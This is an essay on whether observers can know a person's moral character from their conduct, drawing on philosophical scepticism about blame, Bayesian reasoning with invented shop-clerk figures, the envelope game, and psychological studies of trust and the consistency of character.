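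Readers can argue about Huck's motives in this much detail only because he narrates the book and tells them what he was thinking. The two men with guns could judge him only by his words and manner. They took him for a frightened boy with a sick family and gave him forty dollars.

### From the record to the character

These cases suggest a general argument for scepticism about character:

1. Judging an agent requires knowing the agent's reasons.
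2. Any record of conduct fits several different sets of reasons.
3. An observer has only the record of conduct.
4. So an observer cannot know the agent's character.

The argument also relies on an unstated assumption, that nobody can know which of several explanations is true when the evidence fits them all.

The first premise does not hold for every judgement, since the customer in the shop could tell that the clerk was right to return the note without knowing why the clerk did it. People also criticise one another for failures that have no motive. In *Explaining away epistemic skepticism about culpability*, Björnsson discusses someone who promises to buy milk on the way home and forgets. He suggests that this person may deserve "skill blame" for the lapse of memory, as a student may for a stupid mistake in arithmetic, but not moral blame unless they forgot because they cared too little.

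Even when the question is about character, an observer can learn something useful without knowing the agent's reasons. If a nurse has kept the key to a hospital's drug cupboard for ten years and the count has always been right, the hospital has learned something about whether it can trust the nurse with the key, whatever the nurse's motives. But the hospital would want to know those motives before it stopped counting the drugs, because a nurse who had refrained from stealing only for fear of the count might then start. Calling the nurse "honest" implies something about what the nurse would do both with and without the count, so the first premise is right about honesty, though it is wrong about many other things that people say of one another.

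The second premise is true, and Björnsson illustrates it well. Vera opens a museum door and knocks over a vase that a cleaner has left behind it. A security camera would record the same event in all four versions of the case, but Vera's state of mind differs. In the first, she had no reason to expect a vase there. In the second, she had seen its reflection and knew she ought to check, but was in a hurry and hoped for the best. In the third, she suspected it was there and thought she was entitled to risk breaking it, since the museum should not have put it behind a door. In the fourth, she had noticed the vase and admired it, but failed to connect it with the door in front of her.

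An observer may still be able to find out which version is true, because explanations that all fit a record need not be equally likely given that record. Robison points out that people do not ordinarily have to rule out a cardboard façade before they can believe they are looking at a barn, because the façade is not a plausible enough alternative. Similarly, it is logically possible that a neighbour who has nursed her sick husband for nine years has been acting for the sake of her reputation all along, but that possibility alone gives nobody much reason to doubt that she cares about him.

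The sceptic's unstated assumption would also rule out much knowledge that has nothing to do with morals. In another of Robison's examples, Reilly meets a child in a playground who tells him that four plus seven equals eleven. She may understand addition, or she may believe it only because it rhymes, and Reilly can't tell which from her answer alone. But he can set her more sums, or ask her teacher how well she is doing. He might still be wrong after that, but it would be strange to insist that he could never have good reason to think that she can add.

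Reilly's extra questions also cast doubt on the third premise, because it is unclear what a "record of conduct" includes. If it includes only what the camera recorded, Vera's observers usually have more than the record. They may hear her say that she had seen the reflection but was late for something, see her hesitate at the door, or watch her face when the vase breaks. If the record includes all this, an observer does have only the record, but far fewer explanations fit it well. The sceptic needs a record that includes everything an observer could ever have and still leaves Vera's reasons open.

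The sceptic can reply that words and faces may deceive too. Glaucon's unjust man was a persuasive speaker, and an attributor who relies on what people say about themselves will sometimes believe a liar. An observer therefore has to judge the testimony as well as the act. But a lie has to stay consistent with whatever else the observer learns, including what other people report, and most people are less thorough deceivers than Glaucon's unjust man.

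The argument therefore shows that conduct never guarantees a motive. If knowing somebody's character required such a guarantee, an observer could not know it, but then Reilly could not know that the child can add either. A more worrying sceptic would accept ordinary standards of evidence and argue that judgements of blame still fail to meet them.

### Rosen's doubts about blame

The philosopher Gideon Rosen made an argument of this kind in *Skepticism about moral responsibility* (2004). He claimed that an attributor is never justified in being confident that an agent is blameworthy in a particular case, though he did not claim that nobody is ever blameworthy. He first set out what blameworthiness requires, then argued that attributors cannot tell whether the requirement is met in a given case.

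Ignorance is commonly thought to excuse people unless they are to blame for being ignorant. A nurse who didn't check a vial, for example, may be to blame for not knowing what was in it. Suppose Barry keeps sugar and arsenic in similar unlabelled bowls and poisons a guest's tea by mistake. Rosen held that Barry is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from an earlier culpable failure, such as failing to label the bowls.

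But that earlier failure may also have come from ignorance. Perhaps Barry did not label the bowls because he did not know that arsenic was poisonous. Then the attributor has to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance, which may have come from a still earlier failure. Rosen concluded that the agent is to blame only if this series of questions reaches something he did while fully aware that, all things considered, he ought not to do it. Philosophers call such action akrasia.

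The requirement is much harder to meet if moral ignorance can excuse people in the same way as ignorance about arsenic. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, a set of notes for a planned paper, Rosen (1999) argues that it can. He describes a Sumerian lord who owns slaves in a society where nobody has ever questioned slavery, and an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters'. Both do wrong, but Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame them if only extraordinary moral insight would have shown them their mistake.

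Rosen extends this point with the example of Bonnie, who pushes ahead of a parent with two children in the rain and steals their taxi. She later explains that she knew she had no right to it but did not think their interests counted for much. Rosen suggests that Bonnie was ignorant too, because she did not know how much weight those interests have. If he is right, anyone who does wrong after calmly deciding that it is worth it acts from ignorance, and only the akratic wrongdoer does not.

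In the 1999 notes, Rosen set akratic wrongdoing aside, saying he had nothing new to add about it. In the second part of the 2004 argument, he held that nobody can confidently identify it. Suppose that Bill knows he should not lie to his wife, but persuades himself that this particular lie is justified, tells it, and soon afterwards sees again that it was wrong. Rosen calls this ordinary weakness of will. It is not akrasia, because Bill had changed his mind by the time he lied. An observer would see the same lie and the same regret if Bill had known all along that it was wrong. Rosen admitted that he could not confidently tell the two apart even in his own behaviour.

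### Signs of guilt

FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, considers this second part the weakest point in the argument. He says he often knows perfectly well, while eating a bowl of chocolate ice cream, that he should not be eating it. People who play chess online to put off a project also know they should not be doing so. A person who feels guilty while doing something probably does not believe it is all right. Sometimes people admit they knew better. An adulterer who told his wife he had sincerely thought the affair was justified would be hard to believe, and might make matters worse.

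Concealment can also be evidence of what an agent knew. FitzPatrick adapts one of Rosen's cases, in which a doctor orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she did not check the patient's chart. If she had never forgotten such a thing before, she may not be to blame. But suppose she knows she is forgetful and has not asked anyone to check her orders, because asking would be embarrassing. If she also hid that nobody was checking them, she probably knew that somebody should be.

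FitzPatrick concedes that these signs can mislead. Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who committed research fraud, told a court that altering data had come to seem the right thing to do, because people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. He had hidden what he did, but a man who thinks his fraud is justified still has reason to hide it from people who disagree.

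Robison objects that FitzPatrick's signs prove little by themselves. A lapsed Catholic may feel guilty about things she no longer considers wrong. A sincere confession depends on the agent's insight into his own mind, which is what Rosen doubts. Robison thinks such signs become good evidence when the observer already knows a lot about the agent. Suppose that two people, Paul and Mary, commit the same wrong. The observer has known Paul for years, and knows that he believes such acts are wrong, when he tends to give in to temptation, and how he looks when he feels guilty. If Paul looks that way now, the best explanation is that he knew he was doing wrong. The observer has never met Mary, so cannot conclude the same about her.

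This account of how people judge their friends is convincing, but it makes the judgement of one act depend on many earlier judgements about Paul, and a sceptic can ask how the observer arrived at those. Part of the answer may be that the observer already had some general knowledge. Robison notes that anyone who knows how doctors train has some reason to think that a particular doctor knew better, even at a first meeting.

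Rosen's argument may also prove more than he wanted. He thought it left gratitude and admiration untouched, so that people who accepted it could go on treating one another as people. Robison replies with the case of Donna, who gives money to Oxfam a few days before a party at which the guests will speak well of donors. She may have been thinking about the people the money would help or about the party. An observer who sees only the donation cannot tell which, and Donna may deceive herself about it. If this uncertainty rules out confident blame, it should rule out confident praise as well. Kant would readily have accepted that conclusion, at least as a point about certainty, but it makes Rosen's position harder to live with than he thought.

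### Blame without clear-eyed wrongdoing

Other replies reject the first part of the argument, that blame always requires akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes several. Some philosophers think it is enough that the agent believes the act is wrong, even if he isn't thinking about it. A man can then be to blame for an assault even if the thought that it is wrong never comes to mind while he plans it. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be to blame if they act while unsure whether the act is permissible. Both views make blame easier to justify, because an observer no longer has to show that the agent was thinking "I ought not to do this" at the time.

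FitzPatrick goes further. He imagines that Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, sincerely believes that his treatment of poor families is acceptable. Potter has lived for years among people who disagree with him, and he dismisses their arguments without thinking about them, though he would never be so careless about evidence when studying the stock market. FitzPatrick argues that Potter is to blame for his moral ignorance because he could reasonably have been expected to do better, and failed through vices such as arrogance and laziness. On this view, Potter is to blame even if he never realised that he was failing.

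Neil Levy replies that this expectation is not reasonable. Potter can improve his views rationally only if he sees some reason to, and he thinks his critics are fools he can safely ignore. Levy's reply has some force against anyone who thinks that blame must always be fair from the agent's point of view. But it would give more arrogant people a better excuse. FitzPatrick can also fairly answer that Potter already knew from his business what a careful inquiry looks like.

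Björnsson also holds that agents can be to blame without having known better. On his account, people deserve moral blame for something bad when it happened, in a normal way, because they cared less about what matters morally than others could properly demand of them. So the Vera who thought she was entitled to risk the vase is to blame, because she gave too little weight to the damage she might do.

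These last two replies make blame possible in many more cases, but they also change what an observer has to find out. Potter's neighbours need not discover whether he ever knew he was acting wrongly. They do have to judge that he is arrogant, which is already a judgement of character, though they have heard him sneer at his critics for years. A visitor who sees Vera's vase fall has no such history. To tell whether she cared too little or merely failed to connect the vase with the door, the visitor would have to ask her and then decide whether to believe the answer.

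## How much an observed act should change a judgement of character

Conduct can support a judgement about somebody's motives without proving it, so an observer needs a way to tell strong evidence from weak. The observer can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives how confident a person should be in a hypothesis after learning something new. The rule is easiest to use with odds.

If a clerk is honest with probability 0.6, the odds of honesty are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The observer then estimates how likely the observed act would be from an honest clerk and from a dishonest one, and divides the first figure by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. In odds form, the rule is:

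odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. An act is diagnostic if people with one kind of character are much more likely to do it than people with another, so its likelihood ratio is far from 1. An admirable act can have a ratio very close to 1, in which case it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the person who did it.

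### The returned note, watched and unwatched

Some invented figures illustrate this for the clerk whom a customer overpays by ten pounds. The customer initially thinks the clerk is honest with probability 0.6. An honest clerk returns the money 95% of the time, watched or not, and fails to notice the overpayment the other 5%. A dishonest clerk returns it 90% of the time when watched and 30% of the time when unwatched. "Unwatched" means that the clerk thinks nobody will find out, as when a customer deliberately folds the notes together and pretends not to have counted them.

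| What the clerk does (all figures invented) | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | Likelihood ratio | Probability of honesty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the note, watched | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Keeps the note, watched | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Returns the note, unwatched | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 0.83 |
| Keeps the note, unwatched | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

If the clerk returns the note while watched, the new odds are 1.5 × 0.95/0.90 = 1.58, and the probability is 1.58/2.58, or about 0.61. If the clerk returns it unwatched, the odds are 1.5 × 0.95/0.30 = 4.75, and the probability is about 0.83. If the clerk keeps it unwatched, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.05/0.70 = 0.107, and the probability to about 0.10.

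The honest clerk behaves the same way in both settings, so the unwatched return is better evidence only because a dishonest clerk would probably have kept the money. On these figures, about 21 watched returns would equal one unwatched return, but only if each return is independent evidence. If nine dishonest clerks in ten always return money in front of a camera and the tenth never does, a second watched return adds nothing to the first.

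Keeping the note lowers the odds that the clerk is honest by a factor of 14, while returning it unwatched raises them by a factor of about three. Psychologists have noticed a similar asymmetry in how people judge one another. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, explain it by noting that immoral people often behave well, which makes good behaviour ambiguous. But the size of the asymmetry at the till depends on how careful honest clerks are. If they overlooked the second note 30% of the time, keeping it would lower the probability of honesty only to about 0.39.

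The result also depends on the starting probability. A more suspicious customer who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.44 after the same unwatched return, so two attributors can see the same act, reason correctly and still disagree about the clerk. Bayes' rule does not determine which starting probability was right.

Real attributors seldom work with numbers, but their impressions seem to change in roughly this way. Crockett, Everett and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how people infer moral character and concluded that people follow the basic principles of Bayesian inference, but depart from them in ways that may help maintain relationships.

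### A dishonest clerk who suspects a test

If the customer repeated the trick with the folded notes, three unwatched returns in a row would raise the probability of honesty to about 0.98 on the figures above. But a dishonest clerk might guess what the customer is doing. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a dishonest clerk has an even chance of suspecting a test throughout and acting exactly like an honest one.

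The customer now has to consider three kinds of clerk. The clerk is honest with probability 0.6, dishonest and suspicious with probability 0.2, and dishonest and unsuspecting with probability 0.2. An honest clerk returns the money n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, and so does a suspicious one. An unsuspecting clerk does so with probability 0.30ⁿ. After n returns, the probability that the clerk is honest is therefore:

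0.6 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.30ⁿ)

Dividing the top and bottom by 0.95ⁿ simplifies this to:

0.6 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (0.30/0.95)ⁿ)

The last term shrinks towards zero as the returns accumulate but never reaches it, so the probability stays below 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It is about 0.70 after one return, 0.73 after two and 0.74 after three, and later returns add almost nothing. The returns nearly rule out the unsuspecting clerk, but they cannot help the customer tell the honest clerk from the suspicious one, because both behave the same way. The honest clerk remains three times as likely as the suspicious one, as at the start.

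This limit depends mainly on the assumption of perfect imitation. If the suspicious clerk returned the money 90% of the time instead of 95%, twenty returns in a row would raise the probability of honesty to about 0.90, and fifty would raise it to about 0.98. The limit also requires the clerk to remain suspicious throughout, since a single relaxed afternoon could give the customer new evidence. Finally, it requires that the customer have no other evidence, such as a report from somebody who knew the clerk before the tests began.

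The limit depends on the share of dishonest clerks who suspect a test. If only one in ten did, the limit would be about 0.94. The rates of 95% and 30% affect only how quickly the customer approaches it.

This partly supports the sceptic about character, because more of the same evidence will never remove the customer's doubt. But the customer does learn something as the probability of honesty rises from 0.6 towards 0.75. The evidence from bad acts has no corresponding limit. If the clerk keeps the money the first time, the probability falls to about 0.17, and if the clerk goes on keeping it, the probability falls towards zero.

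### Cooperating without looking

So far the customer has considered only whether the clerk returns the note, but how the clerk decides may also be informative. One clerk hands the note over at once, while another looks up at the camera first. Suppose that among clerks who return a note in front of a camera, 80% of the honest ones and 40% of the dishonest ones do so without looking up. On these invented figures, not looking up has a likelihood ratio of 2. Seeing a clerk return the note on camera without looking up therefore raises the probability of honesty from 0.6 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 if the customer considers only the return.

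People react to such differences in everyday life. A colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, designed a model called the envelope game to explain why. Two players meet repeatedly, and each round has four moves:

1. Chance sets player 1's temptation to defect, which here means to let player 2 down. The temptation is low with probability p, which is more than one half, and high with probability 1 − p. A note of its size goes into an envelope.
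2. Player 1 receives the envelope and chooses whether to look inside.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability w.

If player 1 cooperates, player 1 receives a and player 2 receives b. If player 1 defects, player 1 receives c_l when the temptation is low and c_h when it is high, and player 2 receives d. The payoffs satisfy c_h > c_l > a > 0 and b > 0 > d, so player 1 always gets more by defecting in that round, and defecting always hurts player 2. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that pb + (1 − p)d < 0, so player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

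Now suppose that player 1 always cooperates without looking, and that player 2 would leave if player 1 ever looked. The relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so it is worth a/(1 − w) to player 1. If player 1 looks, the relationship is over anyway, and player 1 might as well defect whatever the envelope contains. The average gain from that is pc_l + (1 − p)c_h. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, if:

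a/(1 − w) ≥ pc_l + (1 − p)c_h

Things are different if player 2 tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection. Player 1 can then open every envelope and wait for a high temptation. Cooperation with looking is an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth more than even the high temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h

For example, let a = 1, w = 0.8, p = 0.9, c_l = 2 and c_h = 12, all invented values. The relationship is worth 1/0.2 = 5 to player 1, and the average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. Someone who never looks therefore does better by cooperating, while someone who looks and finds a temptation of 12 does better by defecting, even though it ends the relationship.

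The game always has a third equilibrium, in which player 1 always defects and player 2 always leaves. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that learned or evolved, and these settled into patterns corresponding to the three equilibria. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) also models the idea for players who do not meet repeatedly.

In the model, player 2 has reason to care whether player 1 looks at the temptation only when a high temptation would be worth more to player 1 than the relationship and defection would do serious harm. If a business partner could never gain enough by cheating to make up for losing the partnership, the other partner has no reason to mind if he calculates what he would gain.

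Player 2 learns mainly whether player 1 can be relied on, which is less than Kant wanted to know about the shopkeeper. In the equilibrium, player 1 does better by not looking, so a purely selfish player could adopt the same strategy. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people need not reason this way. They may have learned or evolved to feel that looking is wrong, and such a person could help others with no thought of a reward. That is plausible, but player 2 would see the same unopened envelope from either kind of player.

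### What people infer from a quick decision

An observer can often see how long someone takes to make a decision. Critcher and colleagues asked 119 people to read about Justin and Nate, who each found a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. Justin decided quickly, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Participants thought better of Justin than of Nate in the version where both men handed in the wallets, and worse of him in the version where both kept the money.

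People seem to judge this way because they take speed as a sign of certainty. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Justin's certainty at 6.17 and Nate's at 2.33, and this gap statistically accounted for the difference in how they judged the two men's characters. Critcher and colleagues compare a decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives, which ends quickly if one side is much stronger.

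A second experiment, with 553 students, tested this more directly. In the scenario, Pamela, a poor mother of two, works for a rich man whose interest in her son makes her suspicious. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy, and she accepts or refuses after either three seconds or three days. Participants judged her much more harshly for accepting quickly than for accepting slowly. They judged her only slightly better for refusing quickly than for refusing slowly, and that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They also inferred a stronger motive for her choice, whether money or her son's safety, when she decided quickly.

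These findings conflict with a well-known study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Their participants read about a hospital director who had to choose between paying for a child's transplant and buying equipment, and they thought worse of him the longer he deliberated, even if he finally let the child die. Critcher and colleagues repeated the study with 181 students, using the version in which the child dies, and found the reverse. On a nine-point scale of how severely they would treat the director, the students averaged 4.15 if he had decided quickly and 3.39 if he had decided slowly.

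None of these experiments tested whether quick deciders really have better or worse characters. Critcher and colleagues mention several ways in which speed could mislead an observer. A person may answer quickly because the bad option does not tempt them, or because they have not understood the choice. Another may be slow only because the moral question is new. Huck Finn hesitated over whether to turn Jim in because his conscience misled him.

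### What people infer from a refusal to sacrifice somebody

Observers also judge people by the moral opinions they express. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tests whether people trust those who refuse to push him more than those who would. Psychologists call the refusal "deontological" because it rests on a duty not to kill, whatever the consequences.

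Everett and colleagues measured trust with a game. An investor decides how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back. In a version with real payments and 144 participants, investors sent 59% of their money to a partner who had rejected the push and 40% to one who had approved of it.

Investors also preferred the refuser when a switch would drop the stranger through a trapdoor, sending 67% to the refuser and 56% to the other person. The violence of pushing a man off a bridge could therefore be only part of the reason for the preference. The preference disappeared when the switch diverted the trolley onto a track where one worker was standing. The worker's death is then a side effect, and nobody uses his body to stop the trolley. Everett and colleagues suggest that investors trust people who are unwilling to treat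 others as mere means.

A further experiment supports that explanation. In the scenario, a wounded soldier will be tortured to death if his comrades leave him alive, and he begs his commander either to kill him or not to, depending on the version. Participants generally trusted whoever endorsed doing what the soldier asked, even if it meant killing him, so they were not simply rewarding people for sticking to a rule against killing. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Bostyn and Roets successfully replicated the main finding in 2017.

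Everett and colleagues stressed that they had measured only how trustworthy people seem. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, also measured how trustworthy people are. Investors again sent more to partners who had refused to open the trapdoor (69.2% against 57.7%). But refusers returned about the same share of the money they received as those who would have opened it (33.2% against 34.4%). A second experiment had a similar result for generosity. Observers expected refusers to give away 30% of a small sum and the others 24%, but refusers actually gave 22% and the others 24%.

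In Bayesian terms, the investors treated a refusal as if it had a likelihood ratio well above 1. For this kind of trustworthiness the ratio was probably close to 1, so investors learned very little about how much money would come back from a partner's opinion on the trolley problem. The evidence is limited, since only 72 people played the partner's role in the first experiment and the sums were a few cents. Capraro and colleagues also suggest that refusers might be more loyal to friends and relatives than to anonymous strangers.

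### Whether the cues can be faked

Stating an opinion about a trolley problem requires no sacrifice, and people adjust their opinions to suit their audience. Jin and Peng (2021), in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, had 71 Chinese students prepare for a mock job interview and told them they would be paid more if they did well. Those applying to be a restaurant manager, which calls for competence, gave sacrificing one person to save several an average appropriateness rating of 3.82 out of 7. Those applying to be a receptionist at a mental health centre, which calls for warmth, gave it 2.96. In a follow-up using only the footbridge dilemma, the averages were 3.31 and 1.81, and the shift was related to what the students thought the recruiter wanted to hear. Some of them may have sincerely changed their minds, but their ratings would still have been better evidence of what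 the job called for than of their own character.

Everett and colleagues draw on biology to describe two ways a signal can stay honest. It may depend directly on the quality it indicates. A refusal to push the stranger would be this kind of signal if it came from a real horror of hurting people. Alternatively, sending the signal may be riskier for people who lack the quality. A person who says that lying is always wrong looks like a hypocrite if he is caught lying, and a habitual liar is more likely to be caught. This second mechanism works only if other people find out how the speaker later behaves, and an interviewer may never learn this.

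Not looking at the cost is harder to fake than an opinion, and Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look secretly. They cite evidence that deliberation slows people's reactions, widens their pupils and raises their heart rate. But their assumption covers only looking during the encounter, so a dishonest clerk who located the camera on the first day of the job doesn't need to look at it now.

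In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) let participants choose whether to find out exactly what it would cost them to help somebody. Participants checked less often when others could see whether they had checked, and in another experiment they decided faster when others could see how long they took. Those who helped without calculating were more trustworthy afterwards, so helping this way was still evidence of trustworthiness, even though some people probably did it for show.

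Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated and extended this work with 1,306 pairs of participants in each experiment. They again found that helping without checking the cost was a sign of trustworthiness, though the evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed. They did not find the same for people who paid to punish a cheat. Punishment harms somebody, so observers have more than one possible motive to consider.

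A cue that dishonest people can copy only some of the time has a likelihood ratio above 1. But if the suspicious clerk learns to return the note promptly and without a glance exactly as often as an honest clerk does, those details provide no further evidence and the limit of 0.75 remains. To exceed that limit, the customer would need to see something that the clerk cannot copy or would not want to. A much larger temptation might be enough, because a clerk who has returned ten-pound notes for years in the hope of one day stealing ten thousand pounds has no reason to keep up the pretence once that sum is on the counter. However, the customer would have to risk losing the money to run this test.

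## How stable moral character is and how well acquaintances judge it

The calculations about the clerk assumed that every clerk is either honest or dishonest, and that each kind returns money at a steady rate. Real clerks may not fit these two types. If a person's honesty on Tuesday is a poor guide to their honesty on Friday, an observer has no lasting quality to find, however many folded notes the customer hands over. Some philosophers have drawn roughly that conclusion from experiments in psychology. It would affect colleagues as much as customers, because ten years at the next till give a colleague an advantage only if the clerk has a lasting quality.

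### Schoolchildren, seminarians and a dime

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when they thought nobody would find out. Children marked their own tests with the answers in reach, tried puzzles that they could solve only by peeking, and handled boxes with coins inside. According to *Moral Character* (2025), a review of the psychological research, the correlation between a child's honesty in one situation and in another was only around 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that honesty in the first situation perfectly predicted honesty in the second, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict it.

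In John Darley and Daniel Batson's Good Samaritan experiment, published in 1973, forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then walked to another building to give it. The experimenter told some of them that they were already late, some that they should go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students told they had time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late.

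The topic of the talk seemed to matter less. Of the students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that Darley and Batson did not find statistically significant. Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the sample was too small to show that the parable had no effect. In a related 1978 experiment, Batson and other colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly among students who thought the experimenter badly needed their data. Some of the late seminarians may therefore have cared about the man in the doorway but felt torn between helping him and letting the experimenter down.

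Other experiments in this tradition vary in how well they have replicated. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a woman pick up her dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Two later teams failed to reproduce this. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary adults believed they were giving another man electric shocks, have held up better. Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009, stopping at 150 volts, just after the man first demands to be let out. Seventy percent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with about 82% of Milgram's.

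The relativist Gilbert Harman took results like these to show that people explain conduct by character when the situation explains it better, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. He also thought it dangerous to believe in character. John Doris argued more cautiously. Philosophers since Aristotle have understood a compassionate person as someone who acts compassionately across a wide range of conditions, which surely include being late for a talk. Doris argued that researchers who observe people systematically find few like that. He summarised this, in deliberately crude terms, as "people typically lack character". He allowed for narrow traits, such as honesty on school tests, which a child might have without being honest at games.

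The seminary experiment supports this argument less than it seems to. Darley and Batson saw each student only once, so they could not measure whether the same students would have stopped on another day. Hurry can strongly affect the average student even when there are large and lasting differences between students, just as a cold winter raises everyone's heating bill without making the bills equal. Defenders of character instead have to explain Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.20, which comes from repeated observations of the same children.

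### Averaging over many acts

The most common reply is that one act is a poor sample of a person. A child may cheat on a particular test because the questions were hard or a friend was sitting nearby, and such accidents tend to cancel out over many tests. Suppose that any two acts correlate at r. Then the average of k acts correlates with the average of k other acts at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and with one further act at

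r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.20, the formulas give these results:

| Acts in the record | Correlation with the average of as many other acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The figures in the last column never rise above √0.20, or about 0.45, however long the record grows. Both sides in the debate can therefore be right. A teacher who has watched a class for a year may know very well which children are more honest on the whole and still predict badly who will cheat on Friday. Character can exist as a difference between people's averages, but this is less than Aristotle wanted, and Doris can fairly say that nobody used the word "virtue" to mean a trait that fails whenever a person is running late.

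The psychologist William Fleeson defines a person's honesty as the whole distribution of how honestly that person acts from hour to hour. Two people's distributions can overlap so much that the more honest person sometimes acts less honestly than the other, even though their averages differ for years. Fleeson and colleagues tested the idea on moral traits by asking college students over nine days how honest, compassionate and fair they had just been. *Moral Character* reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.74 between a student's conduct at one point in the day and later that day, and of 0.66 to 0.97 between averages for the two halves of the study.

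Those figures come from the students' own reports, so a student who always thinks well of himself would look as consistent as one who always behaves well. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, avoided this problem by recording people. (Doris is the philosopher who had doubted that most people have character.) Their 186 participants were women with arthritis, adults in a trial of meditation, and women with breast cancer and the people they lived with. Each wore a small device, the Electronically Activated Recorder, which recorded for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Three research assistants listened to all 19,063 clips in which the wearer spoke and noted which of 14 behaviours, if any, each clip contained. Seven were good, including thanking, apologising, sympathising and offering help, and seven were bad, including criticising,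 bragging, complaining and talking down to people.

The 73 people in the meditation trial wore the device on two weekends about ten weeks apart, and the average correlation between the weekends was 0.52. The rate at which they used morally neutral kinds of word, such as prepositions and articles, correlated at 0.45 on average. The correlation was 0.84 for apologising, 0.83 for offering help and 0.78 for complaining, but only 0.05 for expressing gratitude and 0.01 for bragging. So people who complained a lot in the first recording usually complained a lot in the second, and this result doesn't rely on self-reports.

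There are two reasons to be careful with the higher figures. The same assistants coded both of a person's weekends, so an early impression of someone as a complainer could have influenced how they interpreted what they heard later. And, as Bollich and colleagues acknowledge, people may behave consistently because their circumstances stay the same. The couples dealing with breast cancer offered help in 21% of their clips and the meditators in 12%, and character is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

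There is evidence over longer periods for at least one trait, guilt proneness, which is how guilty a person would feel about a wrong even if nobody discovered it. Kim's *Text-Based Unethical Behavior Forecasting* cites research finding that children who reported more of it between ages 10 and 12 broke the law less as young adults.

Christian Miller accepts most of the experimental results but still thinks that most people have stable moral traits, which are neither virtues nor vices. A person with such a trait might reliably help when helping relieves guilt, and just as reliably fail to help when helping could be embarrassing. Someone who saw the person in only one kind of situation would mistake the trait for kindness or coldness. If Miller is right, the customer was wrong to divide clerks into the honest and the dishonest, and should instead have asked which temptations a particular clerk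 gives in to, and in which circumstances. A colleague is much more likely than a customer to find that out.

### What friends and relatives agree on

Psychologists usually test how well acquaintances judge character by comparing their opinions. Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, recruited students and residents of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and asked each to name friends, relatives or co-workers who could describe them. In the final sample, 173 participants and 493 informants filled in the same 41-item questionnaire, and the researchers judged accuracy by comparing one person's answers with another's. The questionnaire covered four specific traits, a general concern for doing the right thing, and being a moral person overall.

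| Trait | Self and informant | Two informants |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Compassion | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Temperance | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Moral concern | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| General morality | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| All six combined | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest on temperance, which covers things like overindulging, and two informants hardly agreed at all about honesty. This is roughly what one would expect if people judge best what they can see. A brother can see somebody overeat, but he can recognise a lie only if he already knows the truth. People also agreed somewhat less on questionnaire items that independent raters judged to depend more on thoughts and intentions.

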